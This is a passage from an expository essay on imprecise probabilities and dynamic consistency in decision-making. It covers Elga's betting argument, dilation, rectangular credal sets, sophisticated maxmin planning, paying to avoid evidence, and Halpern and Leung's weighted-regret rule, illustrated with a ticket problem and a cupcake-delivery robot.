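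Sud then describes a game in which the problem recurs. The agent opens Door 1, 2 or 3, then Door 4, 5 or 6, and its probabilities for a claim range from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the total payoff if the claim is true, followed by the total payoff if it is false.

| | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 / $1 | $5 / $9 | $11 / $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 / $6 | $1 / $14 | $7 / $12 |
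| Door 3 | $12 / $3 | $4 / $11 | $10 / $9 |

At the second stage, each door is best under some distribution, so a permissive agent may open any of them. Whichever door it opens first, it can end up with a pair that pays less either way than another pair it could have chosen. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6, Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 1 and 6, and Doors 3 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6. A maxmin agent with foresight avoids this by opening Doors 3 and 6, which pay at least $9. The game is therefore a problem for permissive rules, not for credal sets in general.

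Mahtani defends a stronger version of Elga's argument by denying that the agent can predict its own bets, which the maxmin reply requires. Someone with no firm opinion about rain on a distant date will waver over paying $0.45 for a $1 ticket on it, then decide on a whim. They could easily have decided otherwise, and they cannot predict what they will do about Bet B. Mahtani regards such instability as typical of imprecise opinion, so a rule that eliminates it misdescribes the opinions that credal sets were meant to capture. Of the rules above, only Plan and Sequence might allow for instability and still forbid refusing both bets, and both face Elga's objections.

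This point is weaker for an artificial agent that applies maxmin to a stored set, since it can compute its later choice. Mahtani also raises a problem for Elga's own position. If rational agents always bet as stably as a single probability requires, almost everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense.

Grilo (2026) endorsed Elga's conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. In the comments, Michael St Jules argued that an agent with a set of probabilities should accept Bet A because this removes any chance of refusing both bets. St Jules described this as ordinary backward induction, which requires no commitment to a plan. It closely resembles Sud's rule. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to leave Bet A optional. St Jules replied that they do when Bet A is offered alone, but need not when the agent knows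 that Bet B will follow. Another commenter, Evan, preferred to treat the case as one choice among four options and rule out "neither" because "both" always beats it, but conceded that this comes close to Sequence.

St Jules's argument is stronger here, because an agent that holds a set of probabilities does not have to evaluate each bet in isolation. But Sud's example of the doors shows that looking ahead does not always protect an agent from exploitation when its later choices remain open.

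### A theorem about dynamic consistency

Elga's case concerns two particular bets, but a theorem by Epstein and Le Breton offers more general support for a single probability. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must act as if it maximised expected utility under one distribution. The most disputed of these axioms is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two plans have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) drop this axiom, keep the others and add dynamic consistency. They prove that the agent must still have a single probability distribution and update it by conditioning.

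Ellsberg's urn of red, blue and yellow marbles helps to explain why. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose someone will draw a marble and announce whether it is yellow before the agent chooses a bet. An agent with these preferences plans, if the marble is not yellow, to pick red from the first pair and "blue or yellow" from the second. But once yellow is ruled out, both pairs amount to the same choice between red and blue. An agent that considers only what is still possible must choose the same colour in both cases, so it has to abandon one of its plans.

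Defenders of credal sets can escape the theorem by rejecting one of its assumptions, such as completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) discusses agents that prefer one option to another only when every distribution in the set agrees. If these agents consider only what is still possible, dynamic consistency leads to measure-by-measure updating. Such an agent may lose a preference when dilation makes its distributions disagree, but it cannot be certain beforehand of acquiring the opposite one. However, it still needs a way to choose when its distributions disagree, as they do over Elga's bets.

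Others require dynamic consistency only for a particular series of observations fixed in advance, not for everything the agent might learn. Epstein and Schneider (2003) give a result for multiple priors in this setting, alongside the standard result that an expected-utility agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule. A third group denies that an agent should consider only what is still possible. In Ellsberg's case, the agent could then justify choosing red with one pair and blue with the other by pointing to what a yellow marble would have paid. Elga's argument about Sally depends on a similar assumption, so anyone who rejects this kind of assumption has an answer to both arguments.

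### The ticket problem with one prior

A single probability clearly helps in the ticket problem, where a naive maxmin agent bought the ticket for $0.60 and sold it for $0.10 whatever X turned out to be. Suppose the agent instead picks one distribution from the same set, so that it still gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. Let p be its probability that X = 1, and let a and b be its probabilities that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 and X = 0. Then

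p × a + (1 − p) × b = 2/3

The later probabilities average to 2/3, so they cannot both be below 2/3. For example, if p is 1/2 and a is 0.90, b is about 0.43. This agent will also buy the ticket for $0.60. If X = 0, it will sell for $0.50 and lose $0.10. But if X = 1, it will not sell for less than $0.90, so the bettor cannot be sure of a profit.

The same protection covers any series of trades that the agent judges favourable, because each has a non-negative expected value under the same distribution. The only restriction is that the distribution must give both values of X a positive probability, since otherwise the agent might see a signal on which it cannot condition. An agent with a set of distributions is equally safe if it accepts only trades that have a non-negative expected value under every distribution in the set, but it will then refuse both of Elga's bets if it judges them one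 at a time.

### The choice of prior

Avoiding a sure loss does little to settle which distribution the agent should pick. These three all belong to the set in the ticket problem:

| Relation between X and Y | Probability that X = 1 | Ticket's value after X = 1 | Ticket's value after X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Always match | 2/3 | $1 | $0 |
| Always differ | 1/3 | $0 | $1 |

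Each row averages to $0.67, so a bettor who knows nothing about X and Y cannot be sure of profiting from any of these agents. But suppose that X and Y always match and the agent has assumed that they always differ. After seeing X = 1, the agent will sell for a few cents a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and a bettor who knows that X and Y match can gain nearly the whole dollar. Experiments can measure how much an artificial agent loses by having a wrong prior, but the agent has to choose its prior before it has any such results.

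Treating all possibilities alike does not determine which probability an agent should hold. Chandler points out that an agent with no opinion about a quantity should presumably have no opinion about its reciprocal either. If a quantity lies between 1/2 and 2, so does its reciprocal. If equal intervals of the quantity are equally probable, the probability that the quantity is below 1 is 1/3. If equal intervals of the reciprocal are equally probable, that probability is 2/3. Both calculations follow the same principle, and the agent has no evidence favouring either.

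Mahtani raises a similar difficulty for people who fall back on 50% whenever they are unsure. Someone who gives rain at midday a probability of 50% should give a lower probability to rain at both 11:50 and midday, but it is hard to see what could determine the exact figure. Grilo believes that a rational being's evidence always determines a unique probability, but accepts that people with limited memories can state it only roughly. St Jules asks whether imprecision is any worse than picking a number because it happened to come to mind.

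Elga's argument requires each agent to have a precise probability, but different agents can have different ones on the same evidence. This makes the position easier to defend, but it leaves the choice of probability arbitrary. In the ticket problem, two agents with exactly the same evidence could take opposite sides of a trade at almost any price, and Elga's argument would not show that either is irrational.

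## The case for keeping the set and planning ahead

An agent that picks a single distribution in the ticket problem has to take a view on how X relates to Y, with no evidence for any view. Defenders of credal sets would rather keep all the possible distributions and update each one. They blame the losses on how the agent chooses, because a naive maxmin agent applies its worst-case rule afresh at each step. Some enlarge the set until the agent's plans and later choices agree, while others have the agent foresee its later choices and plan around them.

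### Dilation as a reasonable response

In the ticket problem, the agent knows how often Y = 1 overall, but not how often Y = 1 among the cases where X = 1. Once it has seen that X = 1, only the second frequency matters, and the agent's evidence allows any value for it. Elga quotes James Joyce's view that imprecise opinions are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On that view, the range widens because the agent's evidence is less specific about the second frequency than about the first.

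The examples that make dilation look absurd usually involve two events that seem unrelated. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that these examples rely on an ambiguity in the word "independent". Two events are stochastically independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. One event is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning it leaves the other's probability unchanged. These conditions are equivalent for a single distribution but not for a set. Suppose an agent's set contains every joint distribution of X and Y. The agent's probability that Y = 1 ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after it sees X, so X is epistemically irrelevant to Y. Yet the set includes distributions under which X and Y always match. If the agent knew that X and Y were stochastically independent, its set would exclude those distributions and dilation would not occur. Without that knowledge,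 the wider range that dilation produces accurately represents what the agent does not know.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but that rule conflicts with conditioning. Walley kept conditioning and changed how the agent compares options. As Grünwald and Halpern describe his approach, one policy is at least as good as another only if its expected loss is no higher under any distribution in the set. Before the agent sees X, predicting 1 has a lower expected loss than tossing a coin under every distribution, by 1/3 to 1/2. After the agent sees X, predicting 1 can be better or worse by up to 1/2, depending on the distribution, so the agent no longer has a preference. Walley shows that conditioning is the only correct way to update for an agent that compares options like this.

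Calibration, however, provides an argument against measure-by-measure updating. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which the forecast was 10%, and likewise for every other figure. Grünwald and Halpern extend the idea to sets. In the ticket problem, the updated range is 0 to 1 after either signal, even though the agent knows that Y = 1 in two-thirds of all these cases. So measure-by-measure updating is not calibrated here, whereas ignoring X is. A defender of such updating can answer that the pooled figure doesn't establish how often Y = 1 when X = 1. That is true, but an agent that faces the problem many times, with both signals, would make fewer mistakes by using the pooled figure.

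### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the plan reversal by treating the agent's uncertainty as a game against a bookie. The first game goes as follows:

1. The bookie chooses a distribution from the agent's credal set.
2. Nature draws X from that distribution, and both players see it.
3. The agent acts.
4. Nature draws Y from the same distribution, given the value of X.
5. The bookie gains whatever the agent loses.

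In the second game, X appears first. The bookie then chooses any distribution in the set that gave this value of X a positive probability, and the game continues from step 3.

In the first game, the bookie has to commit to one relation between X and Y, so the agent does best by always predicting 1. In the second game, the bookie can wait until X is observed and then pick a distribution under which that value means Y = 0, so the agent does better to toss a coin. This difference in timing also affects an agent that has bought the ticket for $0.60 and can now sell it for $0.10.

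| | Bookie chooses before X | Bookie chooses after X |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | Always 1 | Toss a fair coin |
| Highest chance of error | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Best response to the $0.10 offer | Keep the ticket | Sell the ticket |

Within each game, the best policy is the same before and after the agent sees X. The reversal occurs because the agent plans for the first game and then acts as if it were in the second.

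This explanation removes the apparent paradox but does not fully justify the agent's behavior. In the ticket problem, nobody can change how X relates to Y after X has appeared, so the first game is the better description and the agent should keep its ticket. But a maxmin agent that updates measure by measure follows the best policy for the second game. Grünwald and Halpern also show that, if the set is convex, the best policy in the first game is optimal under some single distribution in the set. That distribution depends on the stakes, so the agent cannot choose it once and then discard the rest. The first game therefore supports keeping the set for making plans, but not for updating and choosing again at each step.

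A signal can also carry information about which distribution the bookie chose. Suppose there are only two distributions. X = 0 has a probability of 99% under the first and 1% under the second. If X = 0, Y = 1 has a probability of 99% under the first and 1% under the second. If X = 1, these last two probabilities are swapped. Before the signal, both distributions give Y = 1 a probability of about 98%. In the first game, an agent that sees X = 0 has strong evidence that the bookie chose the first distribution, so it should be confident that Y = 1. In the second game, the signal isn't evidence of the bookie's choice, because the bookie chose after seeing X. Measure-by-measure updating gives Y = 1 a range of 1% to 99% in both games.

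Grünwald and Halpern prove that an agent in the first game does best to ignore signals whose relevance it does not know if, for every probability the set allows for Y, the set also contains a distribution with that probability under which X and Y are independent. But they use the Monty Hall problem to show that the best policy is sometimes neither to ignore the signal nor to condition on it. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host could open either of the others, and the contestant does not know how he would choose. Even if switching doors carries a small penalty, the best plan is always to switch, which wins two-thirds of the time. A contestant who ignores the host's action sees no reason to accept the penalty, so she keeps her door. One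 who updates each measure in the set and then minimises the worst case will switch only about half the time.

### Rectangular sets

Plans and later choices agree if the bookie has the same power in both games. This is the case if the set is rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the signal with other members' probabilities after it. The bookie then gains nothing by waiting for the signal before choosing a distribution, because some distribution in the set already combines the worst cases after each signal.

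Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the condition with three distributions, all of which give each value of X a probability of 1/2:

| Distribution | Y = 1 after X = 0 | Y = 1 after X = 1 | Y = 1 overall | X and Y match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A set that contains only the first two distributions is not rectangular. To be rectangular, it would also have to include the third, which takes its probabilities after X = 0 from the first distribution and those after X = 1 from the second. It would also need the reverse combination, under which X and Y match with probability 1/3.

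The last column, which is an addition to their example, shows why this matters. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if X and Y match. An agent with only the first two distributions values it at $0.50 and will buy it for $0.45. After the agent sees X, the probability of a match is 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other. A naive maxmin agent will then sell the ticket for $0.40 and lose $0.05 for certain. With all four distributions in its set, the agent values the ticket at no more than $0.33 from the start, so it never buys.

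Epstein and Schneider proved the general result in 2003. A maxmin agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if its set is rectangular, every distribution in the set gives every signal a positive probability, and the agent updates measure by measure. They also proved a converse, that an agent whose preferences meet their axioms, including dynamic consistency, can be represented as a maxmin agent with a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern's theorem is about the best policy, not the whole ranking of policies. If the set is rectangular, every policy that is optimal after the signal was also optimal before it. If every distribution also gives every signal a positive probability, every policy that was optimal before the signal is still optimal after it. Their result covers only one signal, but it does not require the set to be convex. For convex, rectangular sets, they show that measure-by-measure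 updating is calibrated and that no other calibrated rule gives narrower ranges.

Rectangularity thus makes measure-by-measure updating safe for an agent that maximises its worst case. It also lets the agent work out a plan one step at a time, which is why the condition is important in robust control too.

### The cost of a rectangular set

In the ticket problem, the smallest rectangular set that contains the agent's original set includes every possible joint distribution of X and Y. The original set allows any probability for X = 1 and, after either signal, any probability for Y = 1, and a rectangular set must include every combination of these. An agent who switches to the rectangular set therefore loses the information that the probability of Y = 1 is 2/3.

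This prevents the sure loss and makes the agent's behaviour consistent, but only because the agent now makes the worse choice before the signal as well as after it. The ticket's lowest expected value is $0 from the start, so the agent refuses to buy it for $0.60, or even for one cent. If it already owns the ticket, it will sell it for $0.10 before seeing any signal, although its original information implies that the ticket is worth $0.67. It also tosses a coin to predict Y from the outset.

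The loss in value depends on how much the signal might reveal. If the agent knows that each value of X has a probability of 1/2, the probability of Y = 1 after either signal must be at least 1/3, so the ticket is worth at least $0.33 under the enlarged set. If the agent also knows that the signal moves the probability by at most five percentage points, this minimum rises to about $0.62. An agent that knows roughly how relevant its signals are therefore gives up little by using a rectangular set.

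Requiring a rectangular set can also eliminate the preferences that motivated credal sets in the first place, as Ellsberg's urn shows. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, and the agent will learn whether the marble drawn is yellow. The probability that it is not yellow can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the probability that it is red given that it is not yellow. A rectangular set must include every combination of these two probabilities, so the probability of red, which the agent knows to be 1/3, now ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent is dynamically consistent and still prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but it now prefers a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "blue or yellow", which reverses the usual Ellsberg preference.

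Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, defend this kind of enlargement. They distinguish the distributions that an agent's information allows from those it uses to make decisions, and show that dynamic consistency may require it to use some that its information rules out, which they call "overselection". Two further axioms limit overselection. Under the first, an agent whose information allows only one distribution should use that distribution. Under the second, an agent should prefer one bet to another if it is better under every distribution the information allows and the next signal will settle both bets. With these axioms, the agent uses only distributions in the smallest rectangular set containing those its information allows. Riedel and colleagues see this limited enlargement as a minimal adjustment by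 an agent that recognises a conflict in advance. In the ticket problem, however, the limit does not exclude any distributions.

An agent can also make its set rectangular by shrinking it. For example, it could keep only the distributions under which X and Y are independent and Y = 1 has probability 2/3. It would then value the ticket at $0.67 throughout. But this treats an unknown relation as known, which is what defenders of credal sets objected to when others proposed a single prior.

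A further limitation is that a set can be rectangular for one sequence of signals but not for another, so the agent has to know in advance what it will observe and in what order. It cannot protect itself against every possible sequence because, by Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, it would then need a single distribution.

### Looking ahead

An agent can keep its set of probabilities and plan around its own future choices. It does this by backward induction, which means working out what it will choose at the last step, treating that choice as fixed, and moving back one step at a time. The economist Robert Strotz called this consistent planning. The agent picks the best plan among those it will carry out. Where it will later be indifferent, it assumes it will do what now seems best.

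Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives an example based on Ellsberg's urn. The agent can take a safe option that pays 1/2 if the marble is red or blue, or it can wait to learn whether the marble is yellow and, if not, bet 1 on either red or blue. If the marble is yellow, both options pay the same fixed amount, either 0 or 1. The table gives the lowest expected payoff of each plan.

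| Plan | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Wait, then bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, then bet on blue | 0 | 2/3 |

Once the agent learns that the marble is not yellow, the lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so it will bet on red whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow pays 0, this is what it planned to do. If yellow pays 1, the best plan is to wait and bet on blue, but the agent knows it would bet on red instead. Waiting would therefore be worth only 1/3, so the agent takes the safe option.

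Economists often describe consistent planning as a game between an agent's successive selves, which makes it hard to say what a single agent is doing. Siniscalchi shows how to identify an agent's foresight from its preferences between whole decision problems. If yellow pays 1, this agent would prefer having only the blue bet available after waiting to having both bets, but it is indifferent between having both and having only red. It must therefore expect to choose red when both are available, and would rather not.

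Foresight also prevents the sure loss in the ticket problem. A sophisticated maxmin agent that expects the $0.10 offer declines to buy the ticket because it cannot rely on itself to keep it. The agent keeps its original set and still knows that the probability of Y = 1 is 2/3, but it misses an expected gain of $0.07.

This protection applies to any agent that starts with nothing at stake, can refuse any offer, and foresees every offer. If it reaches the last offer with no holdings, it can refuse and end with 0, so its choice has a lowest expected value of at least 0. One step earlier, refusing leads to that position after every signal. Refusing therefore has an expected value of at least 0 under every distribution, and so does any option the agent prefers to refusing. The same reasoning extends back to the first offer. A sure loss would have a negative expected value under every distribution,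 so the agent cannot suffer one.

The protection weakens if the agent is unsure which offers will come. Suppose it thinks there is a small chance of the $0.10 offer and that otherwise it can keep the ticket. Buying the ticket gains $0.07 in expectation if the offer does not come and loses $0.50 if it does, so the agent buys if it puts the chance of the offer below about 12%. A bettor who is more likely to make the offer than the agent thinks can still take $0.50 from it each time the offer comes.

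### Paying to avoid evidence

A sophisticated maxmin agent can also be vulnerable because of what it already owns. Suppose it starts with the ticket and expects to see X and then be offered $0.10 for the ticket. It will sell if it sees X, but otherwise it will refuse and keep a ticket worth $0.67. It will therefore pay up to about $0.57 not to see X. Without the offer, it would have no reason to pay, since it would keep the ticket after either signal.

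If someone who controls the signal charges $0.55 to withhold it, the agent pays and keeps its ticket. But it would have been $0.55 richer, whatever X and Y turned out to be, if it had looked at X for free and refused to sell. The earlier argument does not rule this out because the agent began with something to lose. By planning ahead, the agent avoids a bad sale but pays a fee instead, and the other party gains $0.55 without risk.

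An agent that buys the ticket for $0.60 without expecting any of this does even worse. If it then learns of the signal and the coming offer, it will pay the $0.55 fee, because selling would lose $0.50 for certain, while paying has an expected loss of about $0.48. It will then have spent $1.15 on a ticket that can pay at most $1.

An agent with a single probability would never pay such a fee, by Good's theorem. Suppose the agent can choose an act now, or first learn which of several pieces of evidence is true. Let f(a, e) be the probability of evidence e multiplied by the expected utility of act a given e. Choosing now is worth the left-hand side below, and learning first is worth the right-hand side:

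max over a of [sum over e of f(a, e)] ≤ sum over e of [max over a of f(a, e)]

The right-hand side is at least as large because it allows a different act for each piece of evidence. The theorem assumes that learning costs nothing and does not affect the outcomes, so it does not apply to someone who would enjoy a detective novel less after hearing who did it.

Bradley and Steele show how the theorem fails for sets of probabilities. Two urns, X and Y, each hold ten marbles, and a fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the agent knows that all of X's marbles are black and all of Y's are white, betting without learning the urn is worth 1. Learning the urn first raises this to 1.5, because the agent then bets only if the urn is X. Now suppose the agent knows only that there are ten marbles of each colour in total.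 Before it learns the urn, black has a probability of exactly 1/2 and the bet is worth 1. Once it learns the urn, the probability of black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, and a maxmin agent refuses to bet. It will therefore pay up to 1 to avoid learning the urn.

The agent avoids this evidence even though Good's theorem applies to each distribution in its set. Bradley and Steele explain this by comparing the set to a committee. Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could then decide alone whether to bet. But they know that the committee will decide by its worst case and refuse to bet, so both would rather not learn. Siniscalchi finds a similar trade-off, in which ignorance is valuable because it limits what the agent can do later. In the ticket problem, not seeing X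 works like a commitment to keep the ticket, and an agent that could commit directly would not need to pay to avoid seeing X.

### Allowed but never required

Permissive rules handle evidence better. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent using maximality is never required to avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, learning is at least as good as not learning under any distribution in the set, provided the agent later chooses an act that is then best under that distribution. Maximality permits this, because an act that is best under one distribution cannot be worse than a rival under all of them. The agent may therefore choose to learn, and the same holds for E-admissibility.

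But the rule sometimes also allows the agent to pay to avoid the evidence. Under Mrs Black's distribution, learning which urn it is could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on what the committee does after each result. Because the value could be as low as −0.5, the rule lets the agent pay up to 1.5 to avoid learning the urn, whereas a maxmin agent would pay at most 1. A permissive agent could pay 1.4 and then take a bet that leaves it with an expected value of −0.4, even though it could have secured 0 by learning the urn and refusing to bet.

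Bradley and Steele argue that no rule for credal sets can do better. Such a rule has to give up one of two standard principles, ordering or independence. Ordering means that the agent can rank all its options. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. Maxmin keeps ordering but violates independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but prefers the gamble involving B to the one involving A. If it first learns that the gamble will not result in C, it will choose A. It will therefore pay to choose before learning this, because only then can it get the gamble it prefers. Permissive rules give up ordering instead, so they allow this kind of payment but never require it.

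Much therefore depends on whether it is enough that a theory never requires a bad sequence of choices. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, is sympathetic to the view that a theory need only avoid forcing sure losses on an agent. This is a reasonable standard for theories of rationality, since an agent that loses money when its theory allowed it to do better is itself at fault. But someone who builds or relies on an agent needs to know what it will do, and a permissive rule does not determine which of the allowed choices it will make.

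In the ticket problem, an agent that has paid $0.60 for a ticket and seen X may either keep the ticket or sell it for $0.10. If the agent chooses at random with equal chances, it is no longer certain to lose, but it still loses about $0.22 on average, because selling loses $0.50 and keeping gains an expected $0.07. A bettor can expect to profit if the agent sells more than about 12% of the time.

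One remedy requires the agent's whole sequence of choices to be best under some distribution in its set. This prevents an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, but it may not help here. If X = 1, buying and then selling is best under the distribution in which X and Y always differ. If X = 0, it is best under the one in which they always match. An agent that chooses a distribution only after seeing X can therefore sell in both cases, and each sequence of choices, taken separately, meets the requirement. To prevent the sure loss, the agent would have to choose a distribution before seeing X.

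Bradley raises another problem for this kind of remedy. Suppose someone draws two marbles from Ellsberg's urn, replacing the first before drawing the second. The agent chooses between red and blue for the first draw, then between "not blue" and "not red" for the second. Many people would choose red and then "not red", but no distribution strictly favours both choices. Three rules proposed as answers to Elga, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, therefore fail to justify this pattern. Sophisticated maxmin passes both tests, but Bradley objects that it ranks every option, when one reason for using sets was to let an agent suspend judgement.

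The agent could instead keep what it has unless every distribution favours a trade. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) shows why it matters that an agent can decline both sides of a bet. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow. An agent might refuse to pay anything for a ticket that pays $1 if a marble drawn from the urn is blue, or for a similar ticket on yellow. If it had to take one side of every bet, it could end up paying $0.90 for a ticket against blue, $0.90 for one against yellow and $0.60 for one against red. Exactly two of these would pay out, so it would spend $2.40 to get back $2.

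This rule prevents a sure loss without foresight, but after seeing X the agent will refuse to sell the ticket even for $0.95. The rule also needs a default option, and some decisions do not have one. For example, the robot with the cupcakes has to continue, go back or check the box, and none of these counts as declining to choose.

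## The case for weighting each probability by its past success

The responses so far treat all the distributions in a set alike until the evidence rules one out. Halpern and Leung propose weighting each distribution by how well it has predicted the evidence. Poor predictors stay in the set but have less influence on the agent's choices.

### Weights and how evidence changes them

A weighted set pairs each distribution P with a weight α(P) between 0 and 1, and at least one distribution has a weight of 1. An agent with no reason to favour any of them can start them all at 1. When it learns some evidence E, likelihood updating conditions every distribution on E and changes its weight as follows, where the maximum runs over every distribution Q in the set:

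new α(P) = α(P) × P(E) / max over Q of [α(Q) × Q(E)]

The division brings the highest weight back to 1. If several distributions become identical after conditioning, the agent keeps the highest of their weights. The order of the evidence does not matter, because after two pieces of evidence each weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that its distribution gave to both.

The weights behave much like probabilities that each distribution is the right one, and likelihood updating changes them in the same proportions as Bayes' theorem would. But they need not add up to 1, which helps when the set is infinite. If a coin's bias could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, a uniform probability gives each exact bias a probability of zero, but the agent can give each a weight of 1. The agent also does not use the weights to average the distributions, because that would leave it with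 a single probability for each event and make it an ordinary Bayesian.

### Choosing by weighted regret

Halpern and Leung combine the weights with a rule they call minimax weighted expected regret. The agent works out an option's expected regret under each distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight, and takes the highest result:

weighted regret of f = max over P of [α(P) × expected regret of f under P]

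It then chooses the option for which this number is lowest. If all the weights are 1, this rule is ordinary minimax expected regret. If only one distribution has a positive weight, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

In the robot's delivery example, both distributions start with a weight of 1, and the best option is to check the box. The passer-by's report that the first 100 cupcakes are intact had a probability of 0.9 under the one-cake distribution and about 0.35 under the ten-cake one, so the first keeps its weight of 1 and the second falls to about 0.39.

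| Option | Regret if 1 is broken, times 1 | Regret if 10 are broken, times 0.39 | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 3,855 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 1,927 | 4,999 |

The robot now continues the delivery. Under measure-by-measure updating it would still check, because both distributions would still count in full. If the passer-by had reported that the first 990 were intact, the weight of the ten-cake distribution would have fallen below one in 10²¹.

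The weighted-regret robot is more cautious than a Bayesian with even prior odds. The Bayesian would continue after hearing that a single cupcake was intact, because checking is optimal only when the odds are almost exactly even. The robot continues only after hearing that 74 are intact, when the weight of the ten-cake distribution drops just below a half.

### Why the weights multiply regret

Multiplying utilities by the weights works badly with the maxmin rule, which judges an option by its lowest value. A small weight should reduce a distribution's influence, but multiplying a positive utility by a small number can increase it. Suppose an option has an expected utility of 10 under a distribution with a weight of 1, and 20 under one with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying gives 10 and 2, so the option's worst case would come from the distribution the agent trusts less, even though the option does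 better under it.

Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, had already developed a weighted form of maxmin. They allow only utilities of zero or more, divide each expected utility by the weight, and ignore distributions whose weight falls below a threshold. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, object that there is no particular reason to divide by the weight rather than its square, and the choice can change the decision. Suppose there are two distributions, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Option A has an expected utility of 10 under both, while option B has 12 under the first and 4 under the second. A's worst case is 10 under either rule. B's is 8 when dividing by the weight, so the agent chooses A, but 12 when dividing by the square, so the agent chooses B.

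Regret avoids this problem because it is never negative and more of it is worse, so multiplying it by a small weight brings it closer to zero and makes it matter less. Halpern and Leung show that the same direct multiplication works for maxmin if every utility is zero or less, so that outcomes count as losses from some best result. They also reject the threshold because a distribution with a low weight already has little influence, and they see no good reason to ignore it entirely.

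### Learning from a stable source

Weights also address belief inertia. If one fixed distribution generates all the observations, the weights of the distributions closest to it almost surely converge to 1 and all other weights converge to 0. The agent's choices then approach those of someone who maximises expected utility with the right probabilities.

In the earlier example of a coin whose bias lies between 0.25 and 0.75, 70 heads in 100 tosses give a bias of 0.7 a weight of 1, a bias of 0.6 about 0.12, and a bias of 0.5 about 0.0003. An agent that minimises weighted regret will now pay up to about $0.70 for a $1 ticket on heads, which the inert maxmin agent refused to buy for $0.30.

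However, Halpern and Leung stress that likelihood updating is inappropriate if the source is not stable, for example if someone tosses a coin with a different bias each time. It is also inappropriate for predicting a user whose habits change. Suppose that after those 100 tosses someone swaps the coin for one with a bias of 0.3. If 70 of the next 100 tosses land tails, the weights of 0.3 and 0.7 will only just have become equal, and the agent will give the highest weight to 0.5, which is neither coin's bias.

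### How later preferences follow from earlier ones

Halpern and Leung support likelihood updating with an axiom they call menu-dependent dynamic consistency. Let f, g and h be options and E a possible piece of evidence. According to the axiom, an agent prefers f to g after learning E if and only if it prefers the plan "f if E, otherwise h" to the plan "g if E, otherwise h" beforehand. The menu must change in the same way, so every plan available beforehand leads to h if E is false.

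The proof that weighted regret with likelihood updating satisfies this axiom is short. If E is false, all the plans on the menu have the same result, so there is nothing to regret. Only the states in which E is true contribute. In those states, each distribution's contribution is its old weight, times the probability it gave to E, times the expected regret of f given E. By the updating formula, the old weight times the probability of E equals the new weight times a constant K, where K is the maximum in the formula. So

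weighted regret of "f if E, otherwise h" beforehand = K × weighted regret of f after learning E

K is the same for every option, so it cannot change their ranking. In the delivery example, K is 0.9. The robot could decide in advance what to do if it hears that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, and plan to go back otherwise. Its weighted regrets would then be 3,469 for continuing, 4,499 for checking and 9,000 for going back, each 0.9 times the figure in the table.

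The converse also holds. If an agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and Halpern and Leung's ten axioms for weighted regret, the agent must be using likelihood updating. The ten axioms include versions of both ordering and independence, which maxmin and the permissive rules cannot combine. Weighted regret instead violates the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on what else is available.

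The axiom is weaker than full dynamic consistency because it applies only to plans that have the same result if E is false. An agent choosing a plan for the first time usually has to compare plans that differ both if E is true and if E is false.

### The ticket problem with weights

Halpern and Leung do not discuss the ticket problem, but their rule is easy to apply to it. When the agent considers an offer, its menu is to accept or refuse. Before it sees X, every distribution has a weight of 1, so it will pay up to $0.67 for the ticket, as it would without weights.

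Suppose the agent bought the ticket for $0.60, has seen that X = 1, and can sell for $0.55. Without weights, the worst case for keeping the ticket is that X and Y always differ, so Y is certainly 0, and the worst case for selling is that they always match, so Y is certainly 1. Weighting makes both distributions count for less, because they gave X = 1 probabilities of only 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The top weight goes to distributions under which X was certain to be 1, and those still give Y = 1 a probability of 2/3.

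| | Regret from keeping the ticket | Regret from selling it for $0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | $0.55 | $0.45 |
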